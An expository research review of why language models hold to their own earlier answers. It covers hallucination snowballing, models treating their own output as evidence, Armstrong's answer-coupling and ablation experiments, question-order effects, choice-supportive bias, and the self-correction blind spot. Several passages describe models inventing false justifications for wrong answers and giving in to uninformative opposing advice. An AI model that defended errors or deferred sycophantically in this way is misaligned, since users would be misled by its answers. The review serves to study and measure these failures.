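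*Why and How LLMs Hallucinate* (2025) offers a rival explanation based on word associations rather than on the relation between answers and reasons. On this view, a false premise or a repeated wrong answer strengthens learned associations between word sequences and false outcomes, much as mentioning "Lion King" makes "Elton John" more likely. The two explanations overlap, because the link between an answer and its defence is itself a learned association. Their predictions differ when the text denies a hypothesis. If the shop agent writes "the cache is not the problem", simple association would still make more talk of the cache likely, while self-consistency pressure would favour reasons to look elsewhere.

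If the bias comes from training text, other training text should be able to change it. Zhang and colleagues propose fine-tuning on examples that give a wrong solution, then a phrase such as "Sorry, that was incorrect", then the right solution. They had seen GPT-4 correct itself this way in a few cases.

### Own output as evidence

Self-consistency pressure makes a model likely to defend its answer even if it would still rate that answer as doubtful. Writing the answer might also change that rating, if the model treats its own answer as evidence about the world. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch et al., 2021) showed how this can happen in any sequence model that learns from people who had information the model lacks.

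The paper's smallest example has two boxes, one with a prize and one with a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens that box. The model learns from records that show the expert's choice and the result but not what the expert knew. When the model has to choose for itself, it picks a box at random. Because the chosen box always held the prize in the records, the model then becomes certain that it chose correctly, though the true probability is still one half.

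In symbols, let θ be the hidden fact, a the model's own output and o what it observes afterwards. The two ways of updating are:

own output as evidence: P(θ | a, o) ∝ P(θ) × P(a | θ) × P(o | θ, a)

own output as an action: P(θ | do(a), o) ∝ P(θ) × P(o | θ, a)

The notation do(a) means that the model produced a itself, without access to θ. The factor P(a | θ) is the probability that an informed author would write a if θ were true. It belongs in the first line but not in the second. Ortega and colleagues call the resulting error a delusion, a technical term that again implies nothing about experience.

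They also simulated a choice among five slot machines, one of which pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. In one run that used the first formula, the program chose machine 3 in 19 of 20 rounds, although that machine paid out only five times and machine 1 was the best. The program treated its own repeated choices as an expert's recommendation. In all three runs that used the second formula, it tried more machines at first and then mostly chose machine 1.

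For a language model, consider a yes-or-no question to which the model, from everything it has read so far, gives "Yes" a probability of 0.6. The people who wrote its training text knew more. They write "Yes" with probability 0.9 when it is true and 0.2 when it is false. A model that imitates them will write "Yes" with probability 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.62, and suppose that it happens to do so. From an informed author, this "Yes" would be testimony with a likelihood ratio of 0.9/0.2 = 4.5:

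(0.6/0.4) × 4.5 = 6.75, a probability of 0.87

The model sampled the word using only information it already had, so its belief should stay at 0.6. It then receives evidence that favours "No" by 3 to 1.

| Probability that the answer is "Yes" | Before the new evidence | After it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Own word adds nothing (correct) | 0.60 | 0.33 |
| Model wrote "Yes" and treats it as testimony | 0.87 | 0.69 |
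| Model wrote "No" and treats it as testimony | 0.16 | 0.06 |

A model that treats its own "Yes" as testimony still favours "Yes" after evidence that should have changed its mind. If it had written "No", the same evidence would have left it almost certain of "No". Before the evidence arrives, the errors cancel over many runs, since 0.62 × 0.87 + 0.38 × 0.16 = 0.60. An experimenter who looked only at the average belief would therefore find nothing wrong, and has to compare runs in which the model wrote "Yes" with runs in which it wrote "No".

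The calculation is idealised. Its probabilities are invented, and a language model has no separate store of beliefs that it updates by Bayes' rule. The nearest equivalent is the probability it would give to "Yes" if it had to answer again. The calculation also assumes that the model can't tell its own "Yes" from an informed author's, though the labels in a chat may let it. If the model could see and use everything the author knew, the author's answer would give it no new information. Ortega and colleagues therefore expect the effect to be small where observations are informative.

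This explanation could also apply to the flight questions, although the prompt lists every flight and hides nothing. A person who says "Yes, there is a route" has usually traced it, so the "Yes" can look like evidence of a calculation, even though a model that must answer in its first token cannot have traced the route first. Both models rejected nearly all of their own false claims in a new session. That result fits both this account and self-consistency pressure, because under either one the new session removes the answer's influence by removing it from the context.

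*Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) applies the idea to a model that does not know who wrote a research paper and guesses "Maxwell". The text it reads at the next step then names Maxwell as the author. In its training data, people who wrote such sentences had generally seen the title page, so the model continues as if Maxwell were the author. The shop agent could make the same mistake after writing "the cache is probably stale", because engineers who write that have often just looked at a log.

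Douglas and colleagues tested a remedy in a toy game. They trained a small transformer to open a padlock with 15 switches, using records of games played by experts who knew the code. Ten positions in the code were always the same and five changed from game to game, so the model had to guess those five. Yet it predicted success after its own guesses as if an expert had made them. Further training on its own games, with the real outcomes attached, reduced a measure of this overconfidence from 1.39 to 0.18. Its success rate hardly changed (16.3% before, 17.1% after), as expected, because the training taught the model that its own moves were weak evidence about the code but did not reveal the code itself.

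The outcomes are essential to this remedy. Ortega and colleagues warn that if a model's output goes back into its training text without them, as might happen when it spreads across the web, training will confirm the model's errors. Reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on its own outputs and is rewarded for good ones, does provide those outcomes. Douglas and colleagues suggest that it may reduce the problem in AI assistants, but they did not test this in language models.

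### Reasoning before the answer

One way to avoid a wrong one-word guess is to have the model reason before it answers. When Zhang and colleagues added "Let's think step by step" to each question, GPT-4's average error rate fell from 83% to 4% and ChatGPT's from 60% to 9%. The reasoning supplies evidence before the model writes "Yes" or "No", so the answer depends less on a chance draw.

Later reasoning steps still build on the model's own earlier text. In one flight question, ChatGPT listed three flights out of a city that had two, then based its next step on the invented one. In a new session, it rejected that flight. GPT-4 still got 58 of the 1,500 questions wrong, and in 55 of them it had relied on claims it rejected when asked about them separately. Reasoning before answering made snowballing much rarer on these questions, but it did not help GPT-4 recover once a false step was in the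 text.

The errors returned on harder questions. Zhang and colleagues combined three problems into one, for example by asking which of North Carolina, Minnesota and Florida had ever had a senator who went to Princeton. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 got more than half of these questions wrong even when they reasoned step by step. For Llama-2-70B-chat, the instruction to reason step by step had mixed results even on the simple sets.

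Models trained to reason at length may be more likely than those of 2023 to reverse a wrong first answer. If reinforcement learning rewards correct final answers, a trace that corrects a mistake receives more reward than one that defends it, so training can make reversals more common than they are in published text. Chakrabarti ran every model with its reasoning mode off, so the Qwen3 figures do not measure how much this helps. A model can still commit early in a long trace by writing its guess in the first line, as the shop agent did with the cache, and only then calling a tool to check it.

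## How one earlier word changes the answer to another question

In the snowballing experiments, the false reasons defended an answer to the same question. An agent answers a new question at almost every step, so it also matters whether one answer affects the next. Armstrong tested this in 22 open models, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, by changing one word in the model's own earlier turn.

### Two conversations that differ in one word

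In each conversation, the user asks two yes-or-no questions about the same subject, for example "Is chess a sport?" and then "Is chess physically demanding?" Armstrong inserts the model's one-word reply to the first question, which is "Yes" in one version of the conversation and "No" in the other. The versions are otherwise identical, token for token, so any difference in the model's answer to the second question must come from that word.

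The subjects were 120 activities, foods, animals and social groups (such as judges or landlords). Each of the four domains had six questions, and Armstrong paired the questions in both orders, which gives 30 pairs per subject and 3,600 in total. In the main version, the system prompt (the standing instructions at the top of the conversation) told the model to answer as a randomly selected adult in a short opinion survey. Six models also answered as a helpful assistant and, separately, in a survey with "True" and "False" as the answers. The study is a single-author preprint. Armstrong repeated it on three non-overlapping sets of subjects, which makes it less likely that the results depend on which subjects were chosen but doesn't rule out a flaw in the design.

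Armstrong writes ℓ for the log-odds of "Yes" against "No" in the second answer and defines the coupling between two questions as:

coupling(q₁, q₂) = ℓ(q₂ | first answer Yes) − ℓ(q₂ | first answer No)

Suppose a model gives "Yes, chess is physically demanding" a probability of 30% after "Yes, it is a sport" and 20% after "No". The log-odds are −0.85 and −1.39, so the coupling, which is the difference between them, is +0.54. If the two percentages were swapped, it would be −0.54. A positive coupling means the earlier word makes the same word more likely in the next answer, and a negative coupling means it makes the opposite word more likely.

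The same coupling changes a probability much less when that probability is already close to 0% or 100%. A coupling of 2 could raise the probability of "Yes" from 27% to 73%, or from 99.3% to 99.9%. In the instruction-tuned models (those with further training to follow instructions), about two thirds of the test pairs were like the second example, because the model gave its second answer a probability of at least 99% when asked that question alone. In 21 of the 22 models, the probability of "Yes" changed by 6 to 22 percentage points on average. In Qwen3-0.6B, one of the smallest, it changed by 71 points and every coupling was positive. That model had low confidence in nearly all its answers and mostly repeated whichever word was in its earlier turn.

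Armstrong inserts the first answer, so it can be one the model would almost never give, such as "No" to "Is chess a game?" An answer the model generates itself might have a different effect.

It may also be reasonable for the first answer to have some influence on the second. A person who says that most judges are honest is more likely than others to call them trustworthy, so when the model is playing a person, its first answer is evidence about which person that is. This justification is weaker when the model answers as an assistant, because its own "Yes" is not new evidence about judges.

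### From the first answer to the second

The word "Yes" or "No" changes the residual stream at its own position. Armstrong calls the difference the commitment direction of the question q at layer l:

d(q, l) = h(Yes; q, l) − h(No; q, l)

Here h is the residual-stream vector at the answer token. "Commitment" is only a name. Before the first layer, d is just the difference between the input vectors for "Yes" and "No", and it is the same for every question. Later layers combine the word with the question it answers. All versions of the experiment put the word in the model's own turn, so they don't show whether a "Yes" from the user would have the same effect.

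The similarity between two questions' commitment directions predicts their coupling. Armstrong computed each direction from a conversation that contained only that question and its answer, then took the cosine similarity of the two directions, which is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite. Armstrong used half of the subjects to choose the best layer and the other half to test it. On the test half, the rank correlation between similarity and coupling was 0.43 to 0.85, depending on the model, and tended to be higher in larger models. A rank correlation of 1 means that two measures put all the pairs in the same order. Similar wording explains part of the correlation, which was 0.27 to 0.68 after Armstrong controlled for the similarity of the questions' text and of the model's states before answering. In 10 of 12 networks with random weights, the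 correlation was within 0.13 of zero, so the pattern comes mostly from training.

To test whether the direction d causes the shift, Armstrong added it to the answer token in the "No" conversation, which turns the state there into the "Yes" state. This patch reproduces the whole coupling when applied at the bottom of the network. It usually has little effect near the top, because information from the "No" state has already reached later positions. The layer at which the patch stops working therefore shows when the information leaves the answer token. In the Qwen models, the patch kept nearly its full effect until 35% to 65% of the way up the network and then lost it quickly. In the Llama, Gemma and Mistral models, the decline began at 15% to 30% and was gradual.

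Attention heads carry the information to the later positions. Armstrong ranked the heads by their estimated contribution, then took the top ten and replaced their outputs in the "No" conversation with their outputs from the "Yes" conversation.

| Models | Share of the coupling that the top ten heads carry |
| --- | --- |
| Three smallest instruction-tuned models | 106–144% |
| Three base models (4 to 8 billion parameters, no instruction tuning) | 106–134% |
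| Instruction-tuned, 7 to 9 billion parameters | 41–79% |
| Instruction-tuned, 70 to 72 billion parameters | 28–40% |

A share can exceed 100% because the other heads shift the answer in the opposite direction. When Armstrong disabled the top ten heads in the models where they accounted for the whole coupling, a smaller coupling of the opposite sign remained. Ten randomly chosen heads accounted for at most 10% of the coupling in any model.

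Armstrong concludes that more heads read the commitment as models grow, but the trend is uneven. Within the Qwen2.5 family, the share was 41% at 7 billion parameters, 61% at 14 billion, 58% at 32 billion and 28% at 72 billion. Ten heads are also a much smaller fraction of the heads in a large model, so part of the decline would occur even if importance were distributed across heads in the same way.

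### Removing the direction

Armstrong found that the commitment directions for different questions have a large common part. Without this overlap, no single edit could remove the effect. Averaging the directions over many questions gives one shared direction, g, for each layer of a model. Armstrong then ablated g at every position, in all the layers where the information leaves the answer token. As described earlier, this edit sets a vector's component along g to a fixed reference value.

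This left at most 15% of the coupling in any model, and at most 17% when Armstrong grouped the pairs by how sure the model was of its second answer. Ablating a random direction in the instruction-tuned models left 75% to 106%. The percentages are slopes fitted across all pairs, so they could be low partly because remaining positive and negative effects cancel. If two pairs each had a coupling of 2 before the edit, and +1 and −1 after it, the slope would be zero even though both pairs were still coupled.

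The edit also affects text unrelated to the questions. Armstrong measured this damage as the rise in perplexity on Wikipedia passages, and checked how many answers stayed the same when the model was given each question alone.

| Model | Perplexity rise, all positions edited | Perplexity rise, first token spared | Standalone answers kept, all positions edited | Standalone answers kept, first token spared |
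| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma-2-27B | 1,440% | 10% | 83% | 94% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 86% | 0.3% | 72% | 60% |
| Qwen3-32B | 81% | 0.2% | 93% | 95% |
| Qwen3-4B | 44% | 1.3% | 66% | 66% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 15% | 0.3% | 30% | 91% |
| Other 14 instruction-tuned models | up to 8% | up to 1% | 59–98% | 78–99% |

Leaving the first token unedited avoided most of the damage to ordinary text, and the remaining coupling was still at most 14%. The first token is the attention sink, and in many models its vector contains a few extremely large values that act as constants for the rest of the network. The edit's reference value is an average over ordinary tokens, so editing the first token can replace one of these constants with a very different value, which gives every head that attends to the sink the wrong input. Skipping the first token loses little because it comes before the inserted answer, and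 the causal mask prevents it from holding any information about that answer.

This explains why leaving the first token unedited helps, but not why the full edit harmed some models so much more than others. How far the edit moved the first token did not predict the damage (rank correlation 0.01). It moved the token farthest in Qwen2.5-14B, where perplexity rose by 8%, while Gemma-2-27B had one of the smallest shifts and its perplexity rose fifteenfold. A better predictor was how closely g aligned with the direction in which ordinary text varies most (0.73). The edit was most harmful in models that also use g heavily for other purposes.

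Removing g also changed the answers to single questions. Even when the edit spared the first token, Qwen3-1.7B changed 40% of its answers and Qwen3-4B changed 34%. In those models, g carries part of the general tendency to say yes or no, and removing it changes opinions as well as their influence on one another. Armstrong advises testing the edit on the task at hand before deploying it, and did not measure its effect on tasks where one answer should affect the next. For example, an agent that has just confirmed that a backup is complete should let that answer affect whether it deletes the original.

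### Answers that push the other way

A coupling is positive when an earlier answer pulls a later one into agreement. In 15 of the 19 instruction-tuned models, fewer than half of the couplings were positive, so copying the earlier word forward cannot be the whole mechanism. Sun and colleagues found heads that copy whichever answer option they attend to, but copying "Yes" to the next question would make "Yes" more likely there, not less.

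To find what determines the sign of the coupling, Armstrong added a step of fixed length along g to the "No" conversation and recorded how the second answer changed. The response is negative if this step towards "Yes" makes "Yes" a less likely answer to the second question. In 19 of the 20 models tested, the strength and sign of this response predicted the coupling, with rank correlations of 0.40 to 0.95. The size of the first question's effect along g predicted the coupling poorly (−0.14 to 0.29). The sign therefore seems to depend mainly on how the model processes the second question, although Armstrong treats this evidence as correlational.

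Instruction tuning changes how models read the direction. Armstrong compared three base models, which had only learned to continue text, with their instruction-tuned versions.

| Model | Version | Pairs with positive coupling | Questions that read the direction negatively |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mistral-7B | Base | 93% | 0% |
| Mistral-7B | Instruction-tuned | 48% | 49% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Base | 63% | 21% |
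| Qwen2.5-7B | Instruction-tuned | 44% | 43% |
| Qwen3-4B | Base | 74% | 0% |
| Qwen3-4B | Instruction-tuned | 52% | 14% |
| Qwen3-4B | Later instruction-tuned release (2507) | 12% | 96% |

There are only three comparisons, and the share of negative readings varied widely in some models. In Gemma-2-9B it averaged 33%, with a standard deviation of 35 points across the three sets of subjects. The two tuned versions of Qwen3-4B share a base model but had very different shares of negative readings, so the details of the tuning matter more than whether a model was tuned at all.

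A model can show a negative coupling without contradicting itself. A model that has called a tomato a fruit has good reason to be less ready to call it a vegetable. Something similar would happen if the shop agent answered "Yes" to "Is the cache stale?" and then asked itself "Did the price job fail?", because the two are rival explanations. An early "Yes" to one hypothesis can thus entrench it by making a later "No" to its rival more likely.

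But rivalry between questions can't account for all the negative couplings in the 2507 release. Five of the six questions about social groups each ask about a good quality: whether most members are honest, trustworthy, competent, respected or concerned for the public good. Pairs of these questions make up about 17% of all pairs, but only 12% of all couplings were positive. Even if every positive coupling fell among these pairs, about three in ten of these pairs would still have negative couplings, as if calling a group honest made the model less likely to call it trustworthy.

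In the same release, changing the prompt alone can change the sign of the coupling. When Armstrong replaced the survey prompt with the assistant prompt, the share of positive couplings rose from 12% to 81%, with the same weights and questions. The ten heads that mattered most under the survey prompt now pushed the answers the opposite way, with a share of −70%. The similarity of the commitment directions still predicted the coupling (0.60), so the residual stream still contained usable information about the earlier answer, but the heads used it differently. The role seems to matter more than the answer words, because only 18% of couplings were positive when the survey used "True" and "False". In the five other models that Armstrong tested with both prompts, the share of positive couplings changed by at most 17 percentage points, and the same heads kept pushing the answers in the same direction.

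These percentages count only the sign of each coupling, so a negligible coupling counts as much as a large one. They still show that sticking to earlier answers is not a general rule for models. The 2507 release's later answers mostly agree with its earlier ones under one prompt and mostly go against them under the other.

### Question order in surveys

Survey researchers have long known that people's answers depend on the order of the questions. Kang (2026), in *Auditing Question-Order Effects in Large Language Models with the QQ Equality*, cites a 1997 Gallup poll that asked Americans whether Bill Clinton and Al Gore were honest and trustworthy. When the Clinton question came first, 50% said yes about Clinton and 60% about Gore. When the Gore question came first, 68% said yes about Gore and 57% about Clinton. Each man's rating was closer to the other's when he was asked about second, which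 narrowed the gap between them from 18 points to 3.

A question-order effect compares the answers to the same question when it is asked second and when it is asked first, so each earlier reply counts in proportion to how often the model gives it. A coupling instead weights "Yes" and "No" equally. If a model says "Yes" to the first question 99% of the time, its coupling could come almost entirely from the "No" version, which users would hardly ever see. Kang also inserted both replies, but weighted each by the probability that the model would have given it.

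Kang audited the 2507 release of Qwen3-4B, whose couplings changed sign with the prompt in Armstrong's study. In 14 of 18 question pairs, reversing the question order shifted the two answers by a combined total of more than 30 percentage points. Kang tested whether these shifts follow a regularity found in people, for whom the probability that the two answers disagree is nearly the same in both orders (22.1% and 22.5% in the Clinton–Gore poll). By Kang's criterion, the model violated this regularity in 13 pairs and satisfied it in 5.

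Kang gives that count little weight. In 17 of the 18 pairs, the model gave one answer a probability above 99% at most of the points measured, so a small change could move an answer from almost certain to almost impossible. The answer labels also affected the results. For 13 pairs, the model had to reply "A" or "B", using a key that gave each letter's meaning. Swapping the letters should have no effect, but in one pair it changed the difference between the two orders from −0.56 to +0.92, on a scale from −1 to 1.

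Armstrong cites this audit as a measurement of order effects "at scale", but it was a pilot on one model. It is more useful as a warning about the method. Armstrong's couplings should be less sensitive to labels, because the models replied with words rather than arbitrary letters and Armstrong averaged over prompts that listed the two words in either order. The couplings are still probabilities of a forced one-word answer, mostly from models that were nearly certain. Removing g worked equally well whether or not the model was certain, but the similarity of the directions predicted the coupling less well when the model was unsure. The average correlation was 0.53 below 90% certainty and 0.75 above 99%.

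### Runs of verdicts and past cases

Armstrong's conversations are short, every answer is a single word, and no model works as an agent. Experiments with longer earlier text are closer to practical use, but they measure only the models' outputs. In *AMEL*, Temkit (2026) asked twelve models to judge a series of items, such as whether pieces of code were ready for production. Before the test item, the conversation contained 5 to 50 earlier verdicts, usually 90% "yes" or 90% "no". These verdicts shifted the probability of "no" by about five percentage points on average. The effect was about twice as large for items the model was unsure about when it judged them alone, and five earlier verdicts had as much effect as fifty.

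The direction of the shift is less certain than its size. Temkit describes the shift as a pull towards the prevailing verdict, and its formula gives a positive score when the model moves that way, but the average score it reports is −0.054. Temkit's simplest remedy is to judge each item in a new conversation, which suits a grader with independent items but not an agent whose later steps depend on its earlier findings.

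Different parts of the earlier text can also push an answer in opposite directions. Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Precedent Labels and Facts Shift LLM Approval Decisions in Opposite Directions*, gave models a refund or claims policy, a borderline request and three similar past cases, and varied the recorded decisions and the facts of the past cases separately. In DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, changing the decisions from "deny" to "approve" raised approval of the new request by 42 percentage points. With the decisions hidden, past cases that deserved approval lowered approval of the new request by 26 points compared with past cases that deserved denial, perhaps because the new request looked weak beside them.

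An experiment that varied decisions and facts together would have shown only their net effect, and a small net effect could have been mistaken for a lack of influence. The facts also had a larger effect than the decisions when the past cases were near-copies of a different request under the same policy. Changing the decisions in those cases moved approval by only 9 points, but facts that supported approval still lowered it by 22.

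## When the model can see its own answer

The snowballing and coupling experiments always kept the model's earlier answer in its context. To measure the effect of seeing that answer, experimenters also need to test a model that has answered but can't see what it said. This is impossible with people, because they remember their answers. But a language model's only record of its answer is the text in its context, which an experimenter can erase.

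### Hiding the first answer

In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) asked Google's open model Gemma 3 12B to choose between two latitudes for a city, such as 16.8 and 25.3 for Ban Pa Sak. A second prompt repeated the exchange, with either the model's answer or "xx" in its place. It added advice from a fictional adviser, described as another language model with an accuracy between 50% (chance) and 100%. The advice agreed with Gemma's answer, disagreed with it, or had "xx" in place of the adviser's answer. Gemma answered 2,000 questions in each of the 36 combinations.

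Averaged over all three kinds of advice, the model changed its mind in 32.5% of cases when it could not see its first answer and in 13.1% when it could. After opposing advice, the rates were 85.0% and 39.2%. The model never changed its mind when it could see its answer and received no opposing advice. When its answer was hidden and it received no advice, it changed its mind about 12% of the time, to judge from the averages. It had no new information in those cases, so the changes came from random sampling and small differences in the prompt.

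A visible answer therefore prevents some random changes, which is no fault. To tell stability from bias, Kumaran and colleagues also measured confidence. They took the model's scores for "a" and "b" at the point where it had to give its answer and converted them into a probability:

confidence in a = exp(xₐ/τ) / (exp(xₐ/τ) + exp(x_b/τ))

Here xₐ and x_b are the scores, and τ is a constant that moves confidence closer to 50% as τ increases. The researchers set τ to 3.3, the value at which confidence best matched accuracy on 40,000 other questions. With a gap of 5 between the scores, confidence would be 99.3% at τ = 1 but 82% at τ = 3.3. The researchers always tracked confidence in the option the model chose first, even if it later chose the other.

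They compared the result with an ideal observer that follows Bayes' rule. If the model's first confidence is c and the adviser's accuracy is r, opposing advice should give:

odds after the advice = c/(1 − c) × (1 − r)/r

If a model is 80% confident in its answer and an adviser who is right 70% of the time disagrees, its confidence should fall to 63% (odds of 4 × 3/7 = 1.71). Without advice, its confidence should not change, whether or not it can see its answer, because its own answer is not new evidence. Gemma's confidence was almost exactly right on average when it could not see its answer, but 21 percentage points too high when it could. This is choice-supportive bias, in which seeing that it gave an answer makes a model more confident in that answer and less ready to change it.

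### Copying, and whose answer it is

Kumaran and colleagues tested whether the model was copying the visible letter without considering the question again. They asked it which of two two-digit numbers was even, a task it always got right, and sometimes replaced its answer with the wrong one. The model changed the wrong answer 74.5% of the time but its own correct answer only 8.8% of the time, so it must have used the question as well as the earlier answer.

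This rules out blind copying, but seeing a letter could still make the model more likely to choose it. Suppose that seeing a letter adds 2 to its log-odds. An option that the model rates at 65% would rise to 93%, while an obviously wrong option at 0.1% would rise only to 0.7%. The model would still reject wrong answers to easy questions but become overconfident on hard ones. The induction heads described earlier could produce this effect.

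A second control tested whether the bias arose only because text in the context outweighs knowledge stored in the model's weights. The researchers invented cities and listed 400 of them with their latitudes in the prompt, so that the evidence was in the context too. The bias remained. The model changed its answer in 17.2% of cases when that answer was visible and 33.2% when it was hidden.

The bias disappeared when the prompt attributed the first answer to another model of similar size. The model then changed the answer in 33.2% of cases when that answer was visible and 31.3% when it was hidden, a difference that was not statistically significant. Kumaran and colleagues conclude that the bias comes from a drive for self-consistency and applies only to the model's own answers. The result also counts against the explanation that the model is simply drawn to a visible letter, because that effect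 should not depend on whose answer it is.

But the new prompt also described the other model's accuracy as "unknown", right before introducing an adviser whose accuracy was given. That wording gave the model a reason to discount the first answer, whoever wrote it. A cleaner test would have described the model's own accuracy as unknown too. Whether authorship matters may also depend on the task, since an experiment with search agents found no effect of who had produced a dead end.

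### Too much weight on contradiction

The same study found an opposite error when Gemma's answer was hidden. Opposing advice lowered Gemma's confidence 2.58 times as much as it would have lowered an ideal observer's. Its response to agreeing advice was close to ideal, at 1.095 times. The overreaction to opposing advice is easiest to see in how confident Gemma had to be to resist an adviser. An ideal observer should switch only if its confidence is lower than the adviser's accuracy.

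| Adviser's stated accuracy | Ideal observer switches below | Gemma usually switched below |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 50% | 77% |
| 60% | 60% | 92% |
| 70% | 70% | 96% |

The first row is the clearest evidence of overreaction. The prompt stated that 50% was chance, so the adviser's disagreement gave Gemma no information about the right answer. Gemma still gave up most answers in which it had less than 77% confidence.

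When the model could see its answer, it still overreacted to opposing advice, by a factor of 2.0 after Kumaran and colleagues subtracted the boost from seeing the answer. The two biases can therefore operate at the same time. We can apply the average effects to the earlier example, in which a model that is 80% confident meets an opposing adviser with 70% accuracy. The ideal drop in confidence is 16.8 points.

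| Condition | Calculation | Final confidence in the first answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ideal observer | 80 − 16.8 | 63% |
| Answer hidden | 80 − 2.58 × 16.8 | 37% |
| Answer visible | 80 + 21 − 2.0 × 16.8 | 67% |

The model switches answers when it should not if its own answer is hidden. When it can see its answer, it ends up close to the ideal, but only because two errors nearly cancel. Seeing the answer makes the model overconfident when nobody objects, and an objection makes it lose too much confidence. The same model can therefore be both too reluctant and too ready to change its answer. Which error is larger depends on the model and on how reliable the adviser is supposed to be.

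| Model | Switched after opposing advice, answer hidden | Switched, answer visible | Confidence minus ideal, answer hidden | Confidence minus ideal, answer visible |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 3 12B | 85.0% | 39.2% | −30 points | +9 points |
| Gemma 3 27B | 73.8% | 39.2% | −34 points | +1 point |
| GPT-4o | 87.9% | 83.8% | −31 points | −25 points |
| o1-preview | 81.8% | 36.2% | not measured | not measured |

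When GPT-4o received no advice, seeing its own answer reduced its changes of mind from 35.2% to 0.7%, but when it met an objection, seeing the answer hardly reduced them. The researchers tested o1-preview, an early model trained to reason at length, on only 150 questions per condition and could not obtain its confidence scores. All four models date from 2024 or early 2025, so the exact rates are weak evidence about current systems.

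Kumaran and colleagues suggest that training on human preferences may make models defer too much to others. They add that ordinary sycophancy should also inflate the effect of agreement, but the model did not give supporting advice much more weight than it deserved. For the same reason, they found no confirmation bias in this task.

The advice in these experiments explicitly contradicts the first answer, whereas an agent often has to infer the contradiction from evidence. The shop agent, for example, has to work out what a forty-second-old timestamp implies about the cache. If both biases carry over to agents, an agent could be more likely to drop a correct diagnosis when a user says "it isn't the cache" without support than to drop a wrong one when it sees the timestamp.

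### The same error in two places

An experimenter can also keep the words the same and change whose turn they appear in. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) placed the same error either in the model's own unfinished reply or in the user's message. In one example, the question is 1 + 1 and the error is "The answer is 3." The model added nothing when this sentence was in its own reply, but it answered 2 when the sentence was in the user's message.

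Tsui defines the self-correction blind spot as:

blind spot = 1 − P(correct final answer | error in the model's turn) / P(correct final answer | error in the user's message)

A blind spot of 0 means that the model recovers equally often from errors in its own turn and in the user's message, and 1 means that it never recovers from errors in its own turn but sometimes recovers from those in the user's message. On trivial questions, Claude Sonnet 4 recovered from 42.7% of errors in its own turn and 99.7% of errors in the user's message, so its blind spot was 1 − 0.427/0.997, or 57%.

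Tsui compared how often language models correct errors in their own answers with how often they correct the same errors in a user's message. The test used 286 trivial questions, 1,313 school mathematics problems with inserted mistakes, and 448 harder problems with mistakes that language models had made. Across 14 open models not trained to reason at length, the gap averaged 64.5%. Lack of knowledge cannot explain this gap, because a model that can correct an error in a user's message has the knowledge to correct it.

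However, the comparison changes the error's position in the conversation as well as its apparent author. An error in the user's message calls for a reply in a new turn, whereas after an error in its own turn, the model is already partway through a reply and can simply stop. Because the design can't separate authorship from position, Tsui limits the claim to conversational role.

### What "Wait" does

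Tsui then added the word "Wait" after the error in the model's turn. This reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average, which would bring it from 64.5% down to about 7%. The table gives the share of correct final answers, averaged over the 14 models.

| Problems | Error in model's turn | Same, plus "Wait" | Same, plus "But" | Error in user's message |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trivial questions | 50% | 96% | 92% | 91% |
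| School mathematics | 18% | 80% | 61% | 88% |
| Harder mathematics | 20% | 50% | 43% | 62% |

Because "Wait" doesn't tell the model where the error is or what the right answer would be, its effect suggests that the models could already correct most of these errors but were unlikely to continue the text with a correction. Self-consistency pressure predicts this. After a finished answer, a model will most likely stop or carry on, but "Wait" makes stopping unlikely, and human writers often follow the word with a second thought.

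"Wait" is still a hint, because the experimenter adds it only after a mistake. Every item in the benchmark contains an error, so the accuracies above don't measure how often "Wait" would lead a model to abandon a correct answer. This risk needs its own test, because an agent that added "Wait" after every step would add it after many correct ones, and Gemma easily gave in to a worthless adviser.

Tsui attributes the blind spot to training data. In five common instruction-tuning datasets, the median example contains no correction markers such as "Wait", "But" or "Hmm". In two datasets written by reasoning models, the medians are 30 and 170, though these examples are also much longer.

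A fine-tuning experiment gives more direct evidence. Tsui trained Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 reasoning traces that included corrections. The model's recovery rate for errors in its own turn rose from 14% to 62% on the trivial questions, from 2% to 36% on school mathematics and from 2% to 23% on the harder problems. Over 98% of the traces came from non-mathematical sources, so the model probably learned a general habit of correction rather than better mathematics.

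Models trained to reason at length had small or negative blind spots. DeepSeek-R1 reached a correct final answer 91% of the time after an error in its own turn, compared with 57% for DeepSeek-V3, a related model without that training. Adding "Wait" brought DeepSeek-V3 to 90%. Qwen3-32B, using the same weights, recovered 89% of the time with its reasoning mode on and 4.5% with it off, so its training did not remove the blind spot from its direct-answer mode.

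### A direction for conversational role

Tsui compared the model's internal states in the two conditions by taking the average residual-stream vector at the last word of an error in the model's turn and subtracting the average for the same error in the user's turn. Because the words are the same, the resulting direction mainly represents whose turn they are in. Armstrong similarly subtracted "No" states from "Yes" states.

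Shifting the model's state along this direction, towards the user's version, made it correct errors more often. On school mathematics, Llama-3.1-8B went from 1.9% correct to 25.8%, while a shift of the same size in a random direction had no effect. The edit restored only part of the ability, since the model achieved 65.2% when the error really was in the user's message.

"Wait" seems to work through a different mechanism. At the layer Tsui edited, it moved the state by only 9% of the role direction's length in Llama and 1% in Qwen2.5-7B, yet it greatly increased corrections in both. The model can therefore correct an error without first representing it as someone else's. Tsui suggests that models learned from ordinary text to re-examine a claim after such a word, but has not traced this mechanism. The internal measurements cover only these two models.

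### Errors the models made themselves

The 64.5% applies to errors that an experimenter inserted, many of them easy to spot. Tsui also collected errors that three small models had made and left uncorrected, then showed each error to the model that made it, in a user's message. The models corrected only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. They may have lacked the ability to correct the rest, so the blind spot could account for a small share of real mistakes even where it is large on the benchmark.

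A difference in tasks may explain why this result seems to conflict with the snowballing study, in which GPT-4 rejected most of its own false claims in a new session. Zhang and colleagues asked about one isolated claim at a time, while Tsui's models had to find the error in a full answer and then reach the correct result. Moving an agent's work to a new context may help much less if nobody points to the doubtful step.

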